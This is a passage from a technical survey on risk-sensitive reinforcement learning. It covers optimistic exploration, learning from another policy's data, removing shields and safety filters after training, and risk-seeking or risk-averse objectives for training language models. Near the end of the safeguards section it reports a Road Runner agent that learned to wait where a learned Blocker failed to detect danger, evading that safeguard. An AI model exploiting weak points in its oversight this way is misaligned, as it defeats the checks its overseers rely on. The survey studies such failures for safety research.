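Here $Q_R^{+}$ is an optimistic estimate of return and $Q_C^{-}$ is an optimistic (low) estimate of the CVaR of the cost. Both use the disagreement between critics. $\Sigma$ is the variance of the final policy's actions, and δ limits the size of the shift. The weight on cost during exploration is $\bar\lambda = \lambda - (c - Q_C^{-})$, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 3 and a cost limit of c = 5, the weight is 1 for an action with an optimistic cost of 3 and 7 for an action with an optimistic cost of 9.

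The exploration policy is still evaluated only on its worst outcomes, so it remains averse to randomness in outcomes. It is optimistic about what the learner doesn't yet know. A designer can therefore set the aversion and the optimism separately, which a single penalty for "risk" would not allow.

The maze with a guard on the short path shows why this helps. The short path has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it, the long path always has a cost of 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short path's cost is within the limit on average, at 4.7, but is 20 in the worst 5% of episodes. A risk-neutral agent always learned the short path. Over ten runs, an existing risk-averse method found the long path 60% of the time, and ORAC found it every time. With the guard in 10% of episodes, the rates were 30% and 80%. The maze included a small extra reward near the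 long path because agents in early tests got stuck without exploring it.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a building simulation with random power cuts, ORAC's average reward was about 8% better than the existing method's, at nearly the same CVaR. In two robot navigation tasks, the differences in reward were mostly smaller than the spread between seeds. ORAC met a cost limit of 10 in one setting where the existing method did not (9.6 against 11.9), but that result depended on tuning. ORAC exceeded the limit with all four of the other values tested, two for optimism about reward and two for optimism about cost.

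Dual Actor-Critic and ORAC do the reverse of using risk only in exploration: they train a cautious final policy and explore with a bolder one, as the theory of risk-averse learning also recommends. But these experiments evaluate only the final policy, so accidents during training do not count against a method. That is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real road. The ORAC paper says the method does not guarantee safe exploration.

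In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to limit the accidents while keeping the optimism. Their agent also shifts its actions towards higher estimated return, but it shortens the shift so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and each unit of shift adds 4, the agent can shift by at most 0.5. Where the cost is already too high, the agent shifts only in directions that should not raise it. It also reduces the maximum shift when recent costs have exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues report controlled costs during data collection in robot and driving simulations, but acknowledge that this control depends on accurate cost estimates, which the agent lacks early in training.

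### Why networks learn poorly from another policy's data

Every method with two policies relies on a network that learns from actions it didn't choose. Ostrovski and colleagues tested several explanations for why their passive networks did so badly when trained on data from an identical active network.

One possible explanation is that errors in the passive network's values feed back into its own learning targets. To test this, the researchers trained the passive network on the active network's targets instead. This eliminated the overestimation, but the passive network still failed to learn well in all but the easiest games.

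They then froze a trained network's policy and continued training an exact copy of the network on the data the frozen policy produced. The copy started out playing well but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. The same happened with Sarsa and with simple regression on observed returns, so the maximum in Q-learning's target isn't the cause either. Extra updates on the same data made the passive network worse.

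Their explanation is that a network generalises wrongly to actions that are rare in its data. In about 12 of 57 Atari games, the passive network strongly overestimated some actions, and the errors grew during training. An active agent corrects such errors because it tries the overestimated action and gets a worse result than it predicted. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) calls this self-correction. A passive learner prefers the overestimated action just as strongly but never gets the result that would correct its estimate.

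This is a problem for cautious exploration because the actions missing from its data are the dangerous ones. The final policy may then step off the cliff as soon as it is in control, as with the ban on cliff steps.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in groups of learners that share their data. Each of ten networks collected a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. In most of 55 Atari games, the individual networks played worse than a single network trained on the same amount of data, all of which it had collected itself. When the ten networks voted on each action, they often played well enough together to hide this loss.

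Lin and colleagues also separate two properties of the data that usually go together: how well they cover the environment and how far they depart from the learner's own policy. They trained two networks, one of which chose the actions in 90% of episodes and the other in 10%. Both learned from the same data, so coverage was identical, but the second network did much worse. The members of the group of ten did better than the second network, although their data probably departed even further from their own policies. Lin and colleagues conclude that the group's wider coverage was probably a large benefit. Unlike novelty-seeking exploration, cautious exploration does not have wider coverage to offset the mismatch between the data and the learner's policy.

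### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to keep the two policies close. Dual Actor-Critic does this with its KL penalty, DEEP by drawing candidate actions from the task policy, and ORAC by shrinking the shift δ to zero over training. But then changing the final policy's objective again changes the data too, so an experiment can't isolate the effect of either.

Another remedy is to lower the value estimates of actions with little data when choosing the final policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why optimism suits an agent that can still collect data and pessimism suits one that cannot. An optimistic agent soon visits the states it overrates and can correct its estimates, while a learner with a fixed dataset would act on the error. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimism also means that the data have to cover only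 one good policy well, instead of every policy the learner might consider.

*Offline Retraining for Online RL* first has an agent explore optimistically, with a novelty bonus, and then trains a new policy from scratch on all the data, using the task reward and a pessimistic method. This improved two existing methods by 14% and 26% on average in robot manipulation tasks, and a third by 165% on two movement tasks with sparse rewards. The separate retraining step, which Decoupled RL does not have, was critical in the paper's ablations.

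However, pessimism about missing data can look like aversion to risk. Suppose the final learner in the two-route example has a plain objective but subtracts two standard errors from each route's average payoff. If the short route's average is exactly 7, it scores 6.03 on the 731 short trips from plain behaviour and 5.4 on the 269 from penalised behaviour. The long route's payoff is always 6, so nothing is subtracted from it. The learner therefore chooses the short route with the first dataset and the long route with the second, even though its objective is the same. It needs data on about 700 short trips before it chooses the short route.

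The most direct remedy is to let the final policy collect some of the training data. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, having it collect 10% to 20% of the data closed much of the gap, and having it collect half closed the gap completely. For a novelty-seeking agent, this only reduces exploration somewhat. But if a robot's exploration policy is there to prevent falls, the final policy must also travel along the ledge during training, where it will fall on one trip in twenty.

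## Experiments that remove the safeguard after training

Many robots train under a safeguard that checks each action before it happens, such as a shield that forbids unsafe moves, a filter that corrects them, or a person ready to take the controls. If the reward stays the same, a safeguard is an extreme case of accounting for risk only in the behaviour policy, because it rules out dangerous actions completely. Switching it off after training shows what the agent itself has learned.

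The central objection to using risk only in exploration is strongest when the safeguard is removed after training. As with the earlier ban on cliff steps, the agent has no data on dangerous actions and may take one once nothing prevents it. Whether it does depends a lot on what the training data contain when the safeguard is triggered.

### How to record a blocked action

Suppose the cliff robot is on the row above the drop, four steps from the goal (three to the right and one down). A filter replaces every step off the cliff with a step to the right. The true value of moving right is −4, and the true value of stepping down is −113 (−100 for the fall and −13 for the best route from the start). Suppose also that the Q-learning target skips actions with no data, so that moving right gets its correct value.

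| Recorded when the filter replaces "down" with "right" | Value of right | Value of down | Greedy robot without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right" and its outcome | −4 | starting value | falls if values start at 0 |
| nothing | −4 | starting value | falls if values start at 0 |
| "down" with the outcome of "right" | −4 | −4 | falls half the time |
| "down" with that outcome and a penalty of 10 | −4 | −14 | moves right |

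In the third row, the two actions look equally good. A robot that breaks ties at random has to choose correctly on all ten squares above the drop, so it gets across about once in a thousand attempts.

The penalty is the only one of these treatments that gives the robot a reason to stay off the cliff, and the only one that puts risk back into the objective. The agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for each time the safeguard blocks it, so the method belongs in the "both" cell of the four-way design. If such an agent stays safe without its safeguard, that is not evidence that an agent can learn caution from cautious exploration alone.

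Unlike the broader penalty in intrinsic fear, this one lowers only the value of the blocked action, so the robot still takes the edge route.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method, lets the designer either punish a blocked action or give it the reward earned by the safe action that replaces it. With the second option, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, which is harmless while the shield is in place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing. For example, if a filter reduces every excessive speed to 2 metres per second, proposals of 3 and 30 metres per second earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell which was worse.

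Robot learning with human supervisors uses both approaches. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a human takes over, while HIL-SERL adds the human's corrections to its training data.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the treatments on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. Penalising the blocked action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the substitute action helped when the safeguard used the nearest safe action, but hurt when it used a random safe action. The safeguard stayed on throughout, so the low intervention rate is only indirect evidence of how the agent would behave without it.

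### A human overseer and a learned blocker

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person supervise agents learning three Atari games. For 4.5 hours the person watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and the agent received a penalty each time. The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

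With oversight, agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Agents without oversight had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

The Blocker stays on throughout in this design, but Saunders and colleagues counted how often the trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. It did so about once in 80 episodes, despite the penalties. To find out why, they switched off the agent's learning, the randomness in its choices, or both.

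| Choice of actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| random | on | 0.012 |
| deterministic | on | 0.079 |
| random | off | 0.003 |
| deterministic | off | 0 |

The agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone but repeatedly unlearned this as training continued. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. A designer who wants to remove a safeguard should therefore probably freeze the policy first, although the evidence comes from one game with a very simple kind of catastrophe.

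A second comparison did remove the protection while learning continued. After the period of human oversight, these agents still received large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing stopped them from causing one. Their catastrophe rate fell to a low level but didn't appear to be approaching zero in any of the games.

### A safety bound for the policy without its blocker

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove how safe a policy will be after its blocker is gone. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy μ that is safe from the usual starting states, such as braking to a halt. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of an accident, discounted for delay, if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup then takes over. The blocker intervenes if

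$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

With η at 0.5%, the rule blocks an action with a 3% accident risk if the backup's risk is 1%. Because the rule compares the action's risk with the backup's, it doesn't block every action in a state where even the backup would probably fail.

The backup then steers the robot to safety, but in the learner's data the episode ends at the block with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an accident is followed by rewards of 0, so triggering the blocker gives the learner a lower return than an accident would.

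The proof relies on the fact that a policy that never triggers the blocker behaves the same with or without it. A policy close to the optimum of the penalised task can't trigger it often. If the learned policy is within ε of that optimum, its discounted accident probability without the blocker is at most

$$\bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\eta+\sigma}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and σ allows for $\bar Q$ understating the risk. Its return is lower than that of any other policy by at most $2P/(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$, where $P$ is the discounted probability that the blocker would have interrupted that other policy. Blocking therefore costs little return if the best policy would rarely have triggered it.

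The safety bound is loose unless ε and η are very small. At γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, but a shortfall of only ε = 0.5 adds 50 percentage points to the permitted accident probability, and a threshold of η = 0.001 adds another 10. A larger penalty would reduce the contribution of ε but weaken the bound on return.

The theorem is more useful for showing which blockers a designer can remove. Wherever the blocker forbids an action, it must leave at least one other action available. Otherwise, an agent could earn a reward of 1 on each of 50 steps towards a dead end and incur the penalty of 1 only once. The backup would rescue it there during training, but not in deployment.

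Safe behavior during training can be misleading, as an experiment with a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, shows. The runner had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One blocker checked only the predicted height after the proposed action. The agent trained with it broke no limits in training but was consistently unsafe in deployment, when the blocker was removed. Agents trained with blockers that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably left some states with no permitted action. All the SAILR agents were penalized for triggering the blocker, so adding risk to the objective was not enough by itself to ensure safety.

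### The same drone with and without its filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested policies with and without their safety filter. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight for five seconds while staying within limits on its position, speed and angle. The filter simulates the drone's next moves and makes the smallest correction that keeps it safe. In the filtered versions, every training episode also starts from a state that the filter can keep safe, and the reward falls by α times the squared size of each correction. They trained each version with five seeds, and the maximum return is 250.

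| Training | Return with filter in the test | Return without filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| no filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At α = 0.1, the drone had learned to depend on its filter, and its average reward per step fell from 0.85 to 0.04 when the filter was removed. Any positive penalty was enough in the cliff example, but the drone needed a penalty weight of 10 to maintain its return without the filter, and even then the results varied widely.

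A drone can earn a high return without the filter and still be unsafe. The figure of eight extends slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone can track it better by breaking the limits. All the versions broke the limits in tests without the filter, though less often with larger penalties, and none broke them with the filter on.

Filtering during training is therefore useful mainly because it makes training itself safer. It reduced the share of training steps that broke a limit from 83% to 0.2%. Final return was only 2% higher than with the best unfiltered version, a small difference compared with the spread of the results.

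*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found much the same in a two-player version of the game Snake. Once the shield was removed, agents that had trained with it but got no feedback about unsafe actions did worse and broke the safety rules more often than agents that had trained without one. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, and because there was no penalty for unsafe actions, the design really did keep risk out of the objective.

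### Training the policy to imitate the filter

There are other remedies besides a larger penalty. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross a circle with four obstacles in the middle. During training, a central filter prevented collisions by correcting all the robots' actions together. Afterwards, each robot chose its own actions without the filter, based on what it could sense nearby.

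The researchers compared the off-policy method SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL). SAC looks for the action with the highest value according to its value network, which the filter might never have allowed. IQL learns only from actions that the robots actually carried out. Some versions were also trained to imitate the filter. The researchers generated states in which a robot was about to hit something, without any robot having to enter them, then used the filter to find a safe action and trained the policy to copy it.

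| Learner | Collisions, 3 robots (% of episodes) | Goals reached, 3 robots (%) | Collisions, 16 robots (% of episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| IQL | 8.0 | 99.9 | 100 |
| SAC with imitation | 0 | 95.4 | 13 |
| IQL with imitation | 0 | 93.4 | 7 |
| imitation alone | 0 | 93.2 | 2 |

Each result covers 300 episodes without the filter. Learning only from executed actions removed most of the collisions with three robots, but it helped little in the unfamiliar states of a test with 16 robots, two obstacles and no further training, because the filter had kept crowded near-collisions out of the data. Imitation made up for this missing data, and imitation alone gave the fewest collisions in the 16-robot test. Adding the task reward back raised goal-reaching in that test from 92.6% to 99.6% but also caused more collisions.

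A penalty did much worse on the same task. Gadipudi and colleagues also ran CBF-RL, an existing method that penalises both filter interventions and movement too close to obstacles, with the same filter and SAC learner. Collisions without the filter fell from 98.3% to 44% of episodes, but the robots reached only 11% of their goals. Every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something, so the penalty discouraged all of them.

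Imitation does not change the reward, but it scores the policy on how closely it matches the filter, which is a different measure from expected return. In that sense, this method also puts risk into the objective.

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small imitation errors don't accumulate if the robots control their velocity directly. Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from the safety margin around an obstacle, negative inside it. The filter lets the robot approach at a speed of at most $\alpha h$. If the trained policy exceeds this limit by at most $\nu$, its approach speed is at most $\alpha h + \nu$, which reaches zero at $h = -\nu/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and an excess of 0.1 metres per second, the robot can get at most 5 cm into the margin, however long it runs.

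The bound on excess speed must hold wherever the robot goes, so the practice states need to cover the situations it will meet. For robots with momentum, the guarantee can use up most of the margin, and the researchers relied on tests. In flights with three to five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 attempts.

### Keeping the safeguard in deployment

The simplest reply to the objection is to leave the safeguard on after training. The agent then never needs the missing data, because the safeguard stops it from carrying out the dangerous action. But the deployed system then has a permanent constraint, so anyone who gives this reply can no longer hold that risk should be considered only during training.

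In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained two policies. The task policy learns from the task reward alone. The recovery policy learns to reduce the estimated probability of breaking a safety limit, and takes over when the task policy proposes an action for which that estimate is too high. Both the estimate and the recovery policy start from stored examples of violations, so the robot doesn't have to produce every example itself during training. In one simulated task, 1,000 recorded steps provided enough examples.

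After each takeover, the task policy's data pair the action it proposed with the outcome of the recovery action, without a penalty. When the researchers recorded the executed action instead in an ablation, the robot rarely completed the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the opposite, training the value estimate on the executed action. Recording the proposed action is correct if the safeguard stays, because the proposal then leads to the recovery action's outcome, and the agent has to learn this to stop making useless proposals. The record is false if the safeguard is removed, because the agent's proposed action would then be executed.

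In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved between 2 and 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and 3 times as many on a real surgical robot. These figures come from training, with the recovery policy active, so they don't measure how the task policy would behave alone. The task policy isn't penalised for proposing unsafe actions, so there is little reason to expect it to be safe without the recovery policy.

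Agents that will keep their filter also benefit from training with it. In an ablation in *FAITH* (2026), returns were lower when the agent had not adapted to its filter during training, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment "critical" to its method. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a filter doesn't lower long-run performance if it is permissive enough. A stricter filter can lower it, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield may force safe but inferior behaviour in dangerous situations.

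Running the filter also takes time. For Gadipudi and colleagues' robots, the central calculation took 0.3 milliseconds with three robots and 16.9 with twenty, which is a third of the time available for each decision. It also requires every robot's position. The policy without a filter took 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size.

A learned safeguard can also fail because the agent finds its weak points. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and earn more points. An early version of Saunders and colleagues' Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger, and its death rate rose almost to that of an unprotected agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, which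 cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

Training a blocker takes human labour, and more of it if the agent is already careful. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one catastrophic action in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

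## Risk-sensitive objectives in language-model training

Language models can also learn by trial and error. For example, the model writes an answer to a maths problem and a program checks it. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The problem is the state, and the whole answer is one action. The same answer always earns the same reward, so rewards vary only because the model samples its answers at random. Some researchers use risk-sensitive objectives to make the model explore more, and others use them to prevent harmful output.

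### Why a trained model explores little

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples a group of answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the correct ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25 before that division. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

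A pretrained model starts with most of its probability on a few approaches. If the only approach that works has a probability of 1%, a group of 16 sampled answers will miss it about 85% of the time. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training therefore tends to concentrate the model on solutions it already favours.

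Two measures make this visible. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is. A model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other scores 50% on both. A model that solves each problem 40% of the time has a pass@1 of only 40%, but its pass@8 is $1-0.6^8$, or 98%. With $c$ correct answers among $n$ samples, the standard estimate of pass@k is

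$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of groups of $k$ that contain a correct answer.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for larger k. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised the average pass@1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 9.9% to 11.8% but lowered its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

### A risk-seeking objective

Jiang and colleagues replace the average reward on each problem $x$ with

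$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\big]$$

This is the entropic objective with the sign of β reversed, so a positive β now favours risk. As β grows from 0, the score moves from the average reward towards the best reward the model can get. The advantage of an answer becomes

$$A(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r(y')}\big]}-1\right)$$

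and the rest of the training code stays the same. For a group of 16 answers, the formula gives these weights:

| Correct answers | Objective | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | average reward | 0.94 | −0.06 | 1.9 |
| 1 of 16 | β = 2 | 2.14 | −0.14 | 4.3 |
| 15 of 16 | average reward | 0.06 | −0.94 | 1.9 |
| 15 of 16 | β = 2 | 0.03 | −0.43 | 0.9 |

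The average-reward objective gives the hard and the easy problem equal weight, while the risk-sensitive objective at β = 2 gives the hard one five times as much weight as the easy one. But if none of the 16 answers to a problem is correct, they all have an advantage of 0, whatever β is. The risk-sensitive objective therefore gives more weight to a rare success once the model has found it, but doesn't directly help the model find the first one.

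With rewards of 0 and 1, the risk-sensitive and risk-neutral objectives are both highest when every answer is correct, so the model's ideal behavior on any single problem is the same under either. The choice of objective affects how fast the model learns and which problems take priority when it can't master them all.

### How an ordinary update can make the best action rarer

Jiang and colleagues justify risk-seeking with a bandit, a task with a single decision. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the model chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 90% and 9%. The average reward is 0.55, so the best action has an advantage of 0.45 and the middle one only 0.05. But a policy-gradient step multiplies each advantage by the action's current probability. With a step size of 1, the score that determines the middle action's probability therefore rises by 0.045, and the best action's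 score rises by 0.0045. Converting the scores back to probabilities lowers the best action's probability from 1% to 0.97%.

Jiang and colleagues prove that with a large enough β, the step always raises the best action's probability. In this example, the probability rises to 1.003% at β = 4 and 1.09% at β = 20, but only to 1.02% at β = 100. This is consistent with another of their results, that increasing risk-seeking beyond some level slows learning. An action with probability $p$ cannot have an advantage above $(1/p-1)/\beta$, so a very large β shrinks every update.

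Another experiment used a bandit with 100 actions. The policy started near an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. Policies with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, and those with β of 4 or more reached 1.

This argument applies only loosely when answers are checked and given a reward of 0 or 1. The ordinary gradient fails in the example because of an action with an intermediate reward, and no such action exists when there are only two reward levels. In the same simple model with two reward levels, an exact ordinary gradient update always raises the total probability of correct answers. A similar failure might still arise across problems, since one network has to learn them all. The proofs also assume exact gradients, whereas a real group of 16 sampled answers usually contains no example of an action with 1% probability.

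### Results on competition mathematics

Jiang and colleagues trained five models and tested them on six sets of maths problems, mostly from competitions. These are average scores for three of the models, with β = 2 for the risk-seeking version:

| Model | Measure | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Risk-seeking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@1 | 6.7 | 21.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@32 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
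| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 4.9 | 26.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@32 | 28.7 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@1 | 14.8 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@32 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

Risk-seeking training raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 points in these runs and left pass@1 unchanged or slightly higher. With a larger β, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average training reward grew more slowly. On easy problems, the risk-seeking model occasionally made mistakes that the GRPO model did not.

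The gains don't always extend to very large $k$. With several hundred attempts per problem, the risk-seeking versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did no better than the same models before training. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting one.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Another way to favour exploration is to reward the best of several tries, as in ReMax, the objective from *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*. Suppose exactly one of two actions pays 1, and the agent believes with 75% confidence that it is action A. With one try, the agent should always choose A, for an expected reward of 0.75. With two tries and a probability $p$ of choosing A each time, the expected best reward is

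$$0.75\,\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]+0.25\,\big[1-p^2\big]$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.8125 at $p=0.75$. The agent should therefore try the less likely action a quarter of the time, even though it gets no bonus for exploring.

Once it is certain that A gives the reward, the objective for $m$ tries becomes $1-(1-p)^m$, which is also the formula for pass@k on one problem. The best policy is then to always choose A, but a larger $m$ slows the approach to it. At $p=0.9$, the objective's slope is 1 for $m=1$, 0.76 for $m=1.2$ and 0.2 for $m=2$. $m$ does not have to be a whole number, and in a set of small video games the best results came from $m$ between 1.2 and 1.4. In those tests the agent always took its most probable action, which removed the randomness used in training.

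Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, apply the best-of-$k$ idea to language models. Training Gemma 2 9B for $k=8$ instead of $k=1$ raised its pass@16 on a maths benchmark from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. On code, pass@16 rose from 61.0% to 71.9% and pass@1 fell from 37.7% to 35.8%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which ordinary training made little progress, training for $k=8$ raised both scores, pass@1 from 2% to 27% and pass@16 from 8% to 45%.

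Jiang and colleagues got much worse results from this method. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 16.7% on pass@1 and 36.6% on pass@32, below GRPO on both. They attribute this to the method's advantages never being negative. The method credits each answer with its improvement over the best of $k-1$ others, so a wrong answer gets an advantage of 0 and training does not directly lower its probability.

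Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, fix this by subtracting from each answer's credit the average credit the other answers would get without it. With $k=2$ and one correct answer out of four, the correct answer keeps an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. This cut gradient variance by 77% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method, pass@256 improved by 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

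### A risk-averse objective with a similar aim

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also want more exploration but use a risk-averse objective. They group problems into bundles of five and score each bundle by its number of correct answers, because a single problem scored 0 or 1 has hardly any distribution of scores. The objective gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring fifth of bundles and ignores the highest-scoring fifth.

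On six hard maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7% pass@1, compared with 40.4% for GRPO. The biggest gaps were on two 30-question competitions, where a difference of 13 points is only four questions. The average reward during training was almost the same for both methods, but RiskPO did better on the low-scoring bundles and its answers stayed more varied. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundles of five, but without bundling it averaged 65.8%, below GRPO's 66.6%, so the risk measure alone does not explain the gain.

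Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version, and the variety of its answers collapsed. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that variety was lowest at β = 0, because the two groups apply risk to different distributions. Jiang and colleagues apply it to the answers to one problem, where the good tail consists of rare correct answers, so seeking risk shifts weight to hard problems. In Ren and colleagues' method, seeking risk shifts weight to easy problems, because the good tail consists of bundles that the model already answers well. The two successful methods, Jiang and colleagues' risk-seeking one and Ren and colleagues' risk-averse one, therefore both put more weight on hard problems.

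### Risk aversion against harmful output

When the concern is harmful text, the danger lies in the bad tail, meaning the model's worst outputs. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. They increased risk aversion gradually, using a schedule adapted from Greenberg and colleagues.

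On the most negative review prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The last two figures come from three training seeds and vary by about 0.4 and 0.5. Scores on the most toxic prompts improved too. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

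The risk-averse model also did better than the ordinary one across all prompts, which is unexpected because the method gives up average performance to protect the worst cases. One possible reason is that both objectives also penalise moving away from the starting model, and the risk-averse model may have moved further, as its higher perplexity suggests.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, provide a more direct test of average and worst-case behaviour. They trained versions of a small model, Pythia-70M, to maximise the CVaR of the reward at different levels, and scored each version at other levels as well. Higher scores are better:

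| Task | Trained on | Score on worst 20% | Score on worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Avoiding toxic text | worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Positive film reviews | worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |

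The more cautious version did much better in the worst cases on all three tasks. When the score covered most of the distribution, the cautious version scored lower only on the film reviews, and that difference of 0.10 is smaller than the spread between seeds, about 0.25.

Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input. It nearly matched models trained separately for each level, including at levels not used in its training. After training, its operator can therefore choose how cautious it should be.

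### Does the final model keep its attitude to risk?

In all of these methods, the policy being trained also generates the training data, so risk is part of the objective even when the aim is exploration. In the four-way design, GRPO belongs in the "neither" cell and its risk-sensitive alternatives belong in the "both" cell.

The trained models keep much of their objective's attitude to risk. Liu and colleagues' cautious versions stayed cautious in tests, and on maths and code Walder and Karkhanis's models scored best on pass@k when the $k$ in training was close to the $k$ in the test. The ideal policy for a single problem with a checked answer is the same under all these objectives, so differences on such problems must come from limited training or from trade-offs between problems. For harmful text, the ideal policies can also differ, because the penalty for moving away from the starting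 model keeps the output random.

Annealing removes the risk attitude partway through training, so it comes closest to using risk only for exploration. Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k=1$. The final model matched the ordinary one on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k for every larger $k$ they tested, so the early phase had a lasting benefit. Jiang and colleagues tried reducing β over time and switching to the average reward, but neither gave a better pass@1 than keeping β at 2. The two findings are compatible because Jiang and colleagues compared annealing with a risk-seeking run that already roughly matched or beat GRPO on pass@1.

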